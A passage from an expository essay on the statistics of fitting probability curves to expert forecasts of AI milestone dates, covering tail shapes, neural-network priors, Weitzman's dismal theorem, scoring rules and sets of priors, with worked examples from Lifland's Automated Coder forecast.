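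This method represents the expert's answers more faithfully than a single exact curve, at least within the range she was asked about. Beyond her last answer, the estimate returns towards the centre curve, so the analyst's prior determines the tail. For example, a lognormal centre curve through Lifland's 10% and 90% dates gives a chance of about 0.1% that the wait exceeds 780 years. Replacing the normal on the logarithmic scale with a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, matched to the same two dates, raises that chance to 1.5%.

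The analyst can't see this from the band, because the covariance contains g(x) and g(y), which makes the band narrower wherever the centre curve is low. With σ = 0.5 and the lognormal centre, a 95% band for the chance of a wait beyond 780 years reaches only about 0.2%, so it excludes the 1.5% given by the Student-t. Gosling, Oakley and O'Hagan later used a Student-t as the centre curve, which allows heavier tails.

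### Histograms and interpolation

An analyst can also avoid a formula by spreading the probability evenly between adjacent quantiles, which produces a histogram. The analyst then has to decide where the last bin ends. Lifland's mean wait is 23 years if the last 10% of his probability ends 100 years from now, and 68 years if it ends 1,000 years from now.

Some evidence supports using histograms to elicit forecasts. In an experiment by Goldstein and Rothschild, online workers who built a whole distribution in a graphical interface gave more accurate statistics than those who stated the statistics directly. This supports the interface more than the shape of the bins, and an analyst could still smooth the result afterwards.

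Adamczewski's interpolated curves replace the corners with a smooth line through every answer. Using them hardly changed ESPAI's combined dates, and the analyst still has to choose a tail beyond the last answer.

### Priors learned by neural networks

A forecasting model with several uncertain inputs needs a joint prior, which describes how the inputs depend on each other as well as how each one varies. Perepolkin and colleagues point out that exact curves for the separate inputs don't determine that dependence. An analyst has to add it with a copula or some other device. The method in *Expert-elicitation method for non-parametric joint priors using normalizing flows* (Bockting, Radev and Bürkner, 2024) instead learns the whole joint prior at once.

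A *normalizing flow* draws numbers from a simple distribution, such as a normal, and passes them through a series of reversible transformations until they follow a more complicated one. Neural networks control the transformations. If g turns a parameter value θ back into the simple variable, the density of θ is

p(θ) = p₀(g(θ)) × |det g′(θ)|,

where p₀ is the simple density and the last factor corrects for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the space around θ. With one parameter, that factor is just the slope of g.

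To fit the prior, Bockting and colleagues draw parameters from it, simulate the forecasts they imply and compare these with the expert's answers. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the networks to reduce the mismatch. The analyst doesn't have to choose a distribution such as the gamma or lognormal, but Bockting and colleagues note that the flexible prior needs more input from the expert than a parametric one, for example about how the parameters depend on each other. An AI forecaster might have to say how much earlier she would expect full automation of research if she learned that time horizons were doubling every three months. The researchers tested the method in four simulation studies, which can check the algorithm but not whether experts can answer such questions well.

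A flow's tail also depends partly on the simple distribution it starts from. If the transformations never stretch distances by more than some fixed factor, starting from a normal distribution gives tails about as thin as a normal's. An analyst who wants a power-law tail may have to start from a distribution that already has one, which is again a choice of family.

Bockting and Bürkner (2025) describe *elicito*, a Python package that runs this procedure for both parametric and flexible priors. They say the main difficulty is that many priors usually fit the expert's answers equally well, and the one the algorithm finds depends on where it starts. They recommend running the algorithm several times from different starting points and looking at the resulting priors with the expert. If she finds some of them implausible, the analyst needs to ask her more questions.

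When several priors remain plausible, the analyst can average them, weighting each in proportion to exp(−Δ), where Δ is its run's mismatch minus the best run's. With two runs whose mismatches differ by 0.1, the weights are 52% and 48%. The weights measure how well each prior fits, not how likely the expert is to hold it, and the set of runs depends partly on the starting points. Too little information can make a flexible prior far too confident. Bockting and Bürkner warn that its variance may collapse towards zero during fitting, so a prior with fewer built-in assumptions isn't necessarily vaguer.

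### Rating examples

Pitcan (2026), in *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*, changes the question and keeps the simple family. The expert names example values and rates how plausible each one is. The analyst then chooses the parameters θ that minimise

Σ (p(xᵢ; θ) − zᵢ)²,

where xᵢ is an example, zᵢ its rating and p the density of the chosen family. For an AI milestone, she might say that 2031 is twice as plausible as 2040 and ten times as plausible as 2070. She doesn't have to express her ratings as densities, because an extension of the method estimates their scale together with θ.

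Experts are bad at stating densities, as Mikkola and colleagues warn, so Pitcan calculated how large the errors in their ratings can be before the analyst should ignore the ratings and use only the examples. For the normal and beta families he studied, the threshold is an error of roughly 60% in each rating. In simulations with 30 examples, it was 58% for the normal and 65% for the beta. This tolerance is encouraging, but the simulated experts really did hold normal or beta beliefs. The same tolerance is not guaranteed when an analyst fits the wrong family to a long-tailed belief.

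Pitcan also works out which values are most useful for an expert to rate, assuming that every rating has a small minimum error. Without that minimum, if her errors shrank in proportion to the density, the analyst should ask about the most extreme values he could think of. Pitcan calls this advice absurd, since an expert has nothing to contribute about a value she considers impossible. With the minimum error, the best values to ask about for a normal belief lie between 1.1 and 1.6 standard deviations from the centre. Ratings at four standard deviations are about a thousand times less useful. The rating method can therefore estimate the body of the curve quite well, but the family still determines the far tail.

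### What the software offers

Software for these curves is easy to get. Perepolkin's R package, qpd, includes every distribution in the review, and other programmers have implemented the metalog and the Johnson curves in Python. The modelling program Analytica also includes the metalog, and its documentation, *Keelin (MetaLog) distribution*, describes it as one of the most versatile distributions.

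Many general tools still start from the familiar families. Penn's October 2026 description of the bayprior package lists six: beta, normal, gamma, lognormal, exponential and Weibull. None can match all three of Lifland's dates, and the lognormal has the heaviest tail of the six. An analyst can pool several of these priors or mix one with a vague component, and a mixture lengthens the tail somewhat. But the package's test for conflict between prior and data replaces every prior with a normal curve that has the same mean and standard deviation. The log-metalog for Lifland's dates has no finite mean, so the test couldn't handle it unless the analyst worked in logarithms.

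Mikkola and colleagues think researchers neglect elicitation tools in general because the tools don't work with the software statisticians use to build models, many are too hard for people without statistical training, and there are no prominent success stories. A better family of curves would not fix any of these problems. Mikkola and colleagues say their explanation is partly a judgement from experience.

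### When an exact fit is too exact

The best argument for simple families is that experts' numbers are rough. A lognormal fitted to Lifland's three dates by least squares on the logarithmic scale reaches 10% in spring 2027, 50% in spring 2034 and 90% in 2078. The fitted waits differ from his stated ones by 12%, 28% and 12%. Lifland chose his median deliberately, so he would presumably reject a curve that moved it by almost two years. But if a survey respondent gives round numbers, the extra parameter needed to match them exactly might only be fitting her rounding.

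This makes the tail measurably less accurate when an expert's true belief is lognormal. If each of her three stated waits contains an independent error of about 20%, the least-squares lognormal typically misses her 99% wait by a factor of 1.3, and the log-metalog by a factor of 1.75. The log-metalog also overshoots on average because its tail is heavier than a lognormal's. If her belief is instead as lopsided as Lifland's stated forecast, the lognormal is the less accurate of the two. It puts the 99% wait at 233 years, less than half of what even the Johnson curve gives.

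No family of curves makes a distant quantile robust to rounding. If Lifland's 90% date had been 2075 or 2095 instead of 2085, the log-metalog's 99% quantile would be 506 or 1,122 years instead of 780. With the same two changes, a lognormal through his last two dates would give 254 or 473 years. Surely no one's forecast of a date in the 2080s is precise to within ten years, so an analyst should not quote the 99% date from either curve as the expert's view.

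It is easy to measure how closely a curve matches an expert's answers, but a close match doesn't establish that the curve represents the belief behind them well. Perepolkin and colleagues give an example in which the European Food Safety Authority asked experts what share of imported citrus fruit was infested with a certain moth. The experts gave five quantiles. A bounded Johnson curve matched three of them exactly, while the authority's own beta curve only came near them. The Johnson curve is therefore a better record of those three numbers, but the comparison doesn't show which curve would have been closer to the experts' answers if someone had asked about other shares of the fruit.

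Testing that with AI forecasters would be fairly easy. An analyst could ask each of them for seven quantiles, fit every family to the 10%, 50% and 90% answers, and see which best predicts the other four. Mikkola and colleagues stress that showing elicitation improves a whole modelling project takes skilled experts and weeks of work, but this test would take only minutes of each expert's time. It would show whether the log-metalog's 133 years or the shifted lognormal's 114 is typically closer to the 95% dates forecasters give. Their answers for the 99% date may be too unstable to favour any curve, so the analyst should ask for them twice.

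## When does the shape of the tail change a score or a decision?

How much the tail matters depends on what the forecast is for. Suppose four people use Lifland's December forecast for the Automated Coder. A journalist wants the median date. A safety team wants the chance of arrival within three years, to decide whether its tools must be ready by then. A planner wants the chance that nothing arrives this century. A funder has promised a fixed sum every year until the milestone arrives, and wants the expected total. The journalist gets mid-2032 from every curve in the table. The others get these answers:

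| Curve | Arrival before 2029 | No arrival by the end of 2100 | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, first two dates | 23% | 1 in 87,000 | 8 years |
| Lognormal, first two dates | 25% | 1.6% | 13 years |
| Shifted lognormal, all three | 29% | 8% | 31 years |
| Johnson, all three | 27% | 8% | 38 years |
| Log-metalog, all three | 26% | 8% | infinite |
| Singh–Maddala, all three | 26% | 8% | infinite |

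Only the funder's answer depends on the far tail. The safety team's answer changes by only six points between curves, because 2029 lies between two dates that every curve matches. The planner needs a curve that passes through Lifland's 90% date, and any of the last four curves will do because the century ends only about 16 years later.

Even the funder may not need to know the shape of the tail. If he discounts future payments at 3% a year, a payment a century away counts for about a twentieth of one made today. The expected cost is then about ten years' payments under all four exact curves, including the two with infinite means, and about seven under the gamma.

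### Means that never settle

The mean wait is the area under the curve S(t), the chance of waiting longer than t years. If S(t) eventually falls in proportion to t^(−a), that area is infinite whenever a is 1 or less, as it is for the Lomax with Davidson's preferred values and for the Singh–Maddala curve, where a is about 0.77. The Singh–Maddala mean is 38 years if only the first 1,000 years of waiting are counted, about 70 if the first 10,000 are counted, and about 130 if the first 100,000 are. A simulation has the same problem, since the average of 10,000 random draws from this curve will typically be about twice the average of 1,000.

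A mean across respondents can be just as misleading, although it is always finite. In the raw ESPAI answers that Adamczewski tabulates, the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL is 784,000 years, while the median is 70. As with the HLMI answers, nearly all of that mean probably comes from a few replies of "never", which the analysts recorded as 100 million years. Recording them as a billion years would probably have made the mean about ten times larger.

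### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In some decisions, harm grows so fast in the tail that the expected harm is infinite. Martin Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this can happen even when the underlying distribution has thin tails.

Let Y be the change in the logarithm of consumption between now and the distant future, and suppose it is normal with a known mean μ and an unknown spread s. Weitzman gives s a prior proportional to s^(−k) and updates it on n observations. Averaging the normal curve over the posterior for s gives a predictive density proportional to

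(1 + (y − μ)² / (n × v))^(−(n+k)/2),

where v is the average squared distance of the observations from μ. This is a Student-t distribution with n + k − 1 degrees of freedom. (Weitzman says n + k, one more than his formula implies.) The normal's thin tail has become a power law, because the data can't rule out a large spread.

He then asks how much an extra unit of future consumption is worth today. With the usual utility function, its value is proportional to e^(−ηY), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, each halving of consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. If n + k is 11, going from 20 halvings to 21 lowers the Student-t density by about 42%, so value times density more than doubles. The product grows by a larger factor with each further halving, so the expected value is infinite. With more observations, the product starts to grow further out, but no finite number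 of observations prevents it from growing.

The same mathematics applies to waiting times. The lognormal through Lifland's first two dates has a mean wait of 13 years and a 90th percentile of 28 years if its spread is known. If an analyst had instead estimated the spread from ten past technologies, with k = 1, the logarithm of the wait would have a Student-t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. The 90th percentile would rise only to 31 years, but the mean would become infinite.

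Weitzman keeps the answer finite by setting a floor under consumption, based on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If the value placed on survival is 100 times annual consumption, the floor is about 1% of present consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%. His "dismal theorem" is that the expected value grows without limit as the value placed on survival grows without limit, however many observations there are.

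### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem needs limited conditions that many uncertain situations don't meet. His draft *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) works out a simpler case. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of its present level shrinks in proportion to c^p. The expected value of an extra unit is then finite if p is greater than η, so a fat tail alone isn't enough. (Nordhaus's own threshold is more lenient by one, because he puts an exponent for cumulative probabilities into a formula for densities.)

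Nordhaus estimated p from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For all falls of at least about 15%, p was 4.2, well above the η of 2 that Weitzman uses. For falls of more than 70%, p was 2.4 with a standard error of 0.75, so it was less than one standard error above 2. The data give some evidence against an infinite expectation, but that evidence is weakest for the largest disasters, which matter most.

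Nordhaus also objects to the utility function, which treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. A society that followed it would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 10^(−1,000,000). And if physics sets an upper limit on warming, the expected loss is finite. Nordhaus suggests a limit of about 12°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, based on ice-core data.

Weitzman had already objected that cutting off the tail replaces infinity with a large number whose size depends on where the analyst makes the cut. The mean of the Singh–Maddala curve depends on the cut-off in the same way. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009), he adds that Nordhaus uses the same utility function in his own climate models, so if its behaviour at extremes is suspect, the results of those models are suspect too. This is a fair point about both sides' numbers, but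 it doesn't show that the true expected loss is unbounded.

Nordhaus points out that a policy may not depend on the tail even if the expected loss does. For example, if nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they make no difference to the choice of policy. He also suggests a test, using earthquake safety as an example. A planner works out how far from a fault to build, counting only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance a year, then repeats the calculation, lowering the cutoff to 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. The planner can stop if the distance levels off, but if it keeps growing, the answer depends on a part of the distribution that nobody knows.

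### What a thin tail costs in a score

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is *proper* if a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating what she believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, review the two main rules for quantities such as dates. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) compares the whole cumulative curve F with the outcome x:

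CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy,

where 1{y ≥ x} is 0 before the outcome and 1 from then on. Lower is better in this version, and the result is in the units of the forecast, here years. For a forecast of a single date, it is simply the number of years by which the date was wrong.

The table gives scores for two curves fitted to Lifland's forecast, the gamma through his first two dates and the Johnson curve through all three. The Johnson curve suits this comparison better because its mean is finite, and the true distribution is guaranteed to be the only one with the best expected CRPS only among distributions with finite means. The log penalty is minus the base-2 logarithm of the density per year.

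| Arrival at the start of | Gamma, log penalty | Johnson, log penalty | Gamma, CRPS | Johnson, CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 4.5 bits | 5.4 bits | 2.2 years | 4.2 years |
| 2096 | 17.9 bits | 9.8 bits | 58 years | 44 years |

If the milestone arrives in 2036, the gamma scores slightly better because it puts more probability near that year. If it arrives in 2096, the gamma scores eight bits worse, far more than the one or two bits that a forum participant guessed a simple family would lose. Under the CRPS, the gamma's penalty is only about a third higher than the Johnson's. *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions with an application to probabilistic* (2012) reports the common criticism that the logarithmic score penalises unlikely events so heavily that it is sensitive to outliers. That heavy penalty is a reason to use the score if a forecaster wants to discourage false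 certainty.

Mixing in a little of the heavier-tailed curve protects a forecast against a very late arrival and can worsen its score only slightly. A forecast that is 90% gamma and 10% Johnson can never score more than 0.15 bits worse than the gamma alone, because its density is always at least 90% of the gamma's. If the milestone arrives in 2096, the mixture scores 4.8 bits better.

This also explains why scores can't reveal the true shape of a tail. If an analyst mixes one part in a thousand of a log-metalog into the gamma, the mixture has a power-law tail and an infinite mean, but its logarithmic score is never more than 0.0015 bits worse than the gamma's. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of extremes using continuous ranked probability score distributions* (2019) proved a similar result for the CRPS, including versions that give extra weight to extreme outcomes. Brehmer and Strokorb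 (2019) extended it to every proper scoring rule in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*. For any true distribution, some forecast with a heavier tail has an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible, provided the rule can score heavier-tailed forecasts.

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) considers using several scoring rules at once, but questions whether proper scores are the right tool for telling correct tails from incorrect ones. A score that did only that couldn't rank two imperfect forecasts, and ranking forecasts is the main reason for using scores. For most purposes, this weakness of proper scores matters little. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that users often care about a high quantile rather than the exact rate at which the tail falls, and a scoring rule can test a quantile.

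### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

A forecast of an arrival date can be scored against only one outcome, which may be decades away. Until then, the only evidence for scoring it is that the milestone hasn't arrived. The Johnson curve gives a 39% chance of ten years passing without an Automated Coder, and the gamma gives 31%, so ten such years would favour the Johnson by odds of only 1.25 to 1. If the milestone still hasn't arrived by 2085, the Johnson and the log-metalog will have identical scores, because both gave that outcome a 10% chance.

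Questions about next year's benchmark scores or time horizons resolve quickly and in larger numbers. Their results have already shown that forecasters' medians were often too low, and with enough of them an analyst can check whether stated ranges are too narrow. But even with 100 independent questions and perfectly calibrated forecasts, there is a 37% chance that no result lands above its forecast's 99% quantile. Accuracy on these questions also may not carry over to forecasts for distant dates.

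### Several priors instead of one

If neither the expert nor the data can settle the tail, an analyst can use a set of priors and report how far the answer varies across it. The statistician James Berger promoted a version called a *contamination class*. It contains every distribution of the form

(1 − ε) × P₀ + ε × Q,

where P₀ is the analyst's best curve, Q can be any distribution at all, and ε is the share of belief she is willing to leave open. If P₀ gives an event probability p, the set gives it anything from (1 − ε)p to (1 − ε)p + ε.

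With the Johnson curve as P₀ and ε at 10%, the chance of an Automated Coder before 2029 is between 25% and 35%, and the chance of no arrival this century is between 7% and 17%. The mean wait can be anything from 34 years to infinity, which correctly reflects how little we can infer about it from Lifland's three dates.

Peter Walley's theory of *imprecise probabilities* is based on bets and doesn't require choosing a single best curve. A person's lower probability for an event is the highest price she would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens. Her upper probability is the lowest price at which she would sell one. Someone who would pay at most 25 cents and sell for at least 35 has no single probability in between. This describes many AI experts rather well, given how much their answers change with how the question is asked.

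The usual objection to wide sets of priors is that they may not determine a decision. Suppose the safety team's preparations are worthwhile if the chance of arrival before 2029 is above 20%. Every prior in the set then supports them. If the threshold is 30%, some priors support the preparations and others don't, but the team still has to decide. It could plan for the worst case in the set, but then the most extreme prior determines the decision, and the analyst's choice of ε matters as much as the choice of tail did before.

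New evidence can make the problem worse by widening the range. Before any evidence, the range for any one event is at most ten points wide. After ten years without an Automated Coder, the chance of one in the following ten years lies anywhere between 29% and 52%, a range more than twice as wide. This is because Q's probability may all lie on dates after the first ten years. Those ten years then rule out none of Q's probability but most of P₀'s.

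An analyst can narrow the set by excluding shapes that no expert would defend, such as a Q that puts all its probability in one month. It is simpler to fit a few plausible families and publish all their answers, as in the table of Lifland's forecast. The range from 23% to 29% is narrow enough for most decisions about the next three years, but the means range from eight years to infinity, so a funder should not budget from a mean.

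### Checking a fitted curve

Plotting the hazard rate makes it easier to see faults that are hard to spot on a cumulative curve. The shifted lognormal passes smoothly through all three of Lifland's dates, but its hazard is zero until late December 2026 and then jumps to 22% a year by March 2027. The Singh–Maddala's hazard rises gradually to about 13% a year in the second half of 2028. An analyst with no reason to expect a sudden change at the end of 2026 should reject the shifted lognormal.

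The analyst should also show the expert what the curve implies beyond her answers. If Lifland had no view on the log-metalog's 0.8% chance of a wait longer than a thousand years, the analyst shouldn't publish anything that depends on that number.

The last check is to refit with a second family whose tail is clearly different and compare the number used in the decision. Comparing a gamma with a Weibull is a weak check, since both have thin tails here. Comparing a gamma with a log-metalog would show the safety team that its answer is fairly secure, and show the planner that the fit must match the 90% date. If the decision depends on an expected cost, the analyst can also apply Nordhaus's test, recalculating the expected cost with waits capped at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years. If the cost keeps rising with the cap, another quantile from the expert is unlikely to help, and the funder would do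 better to limit the commitment.
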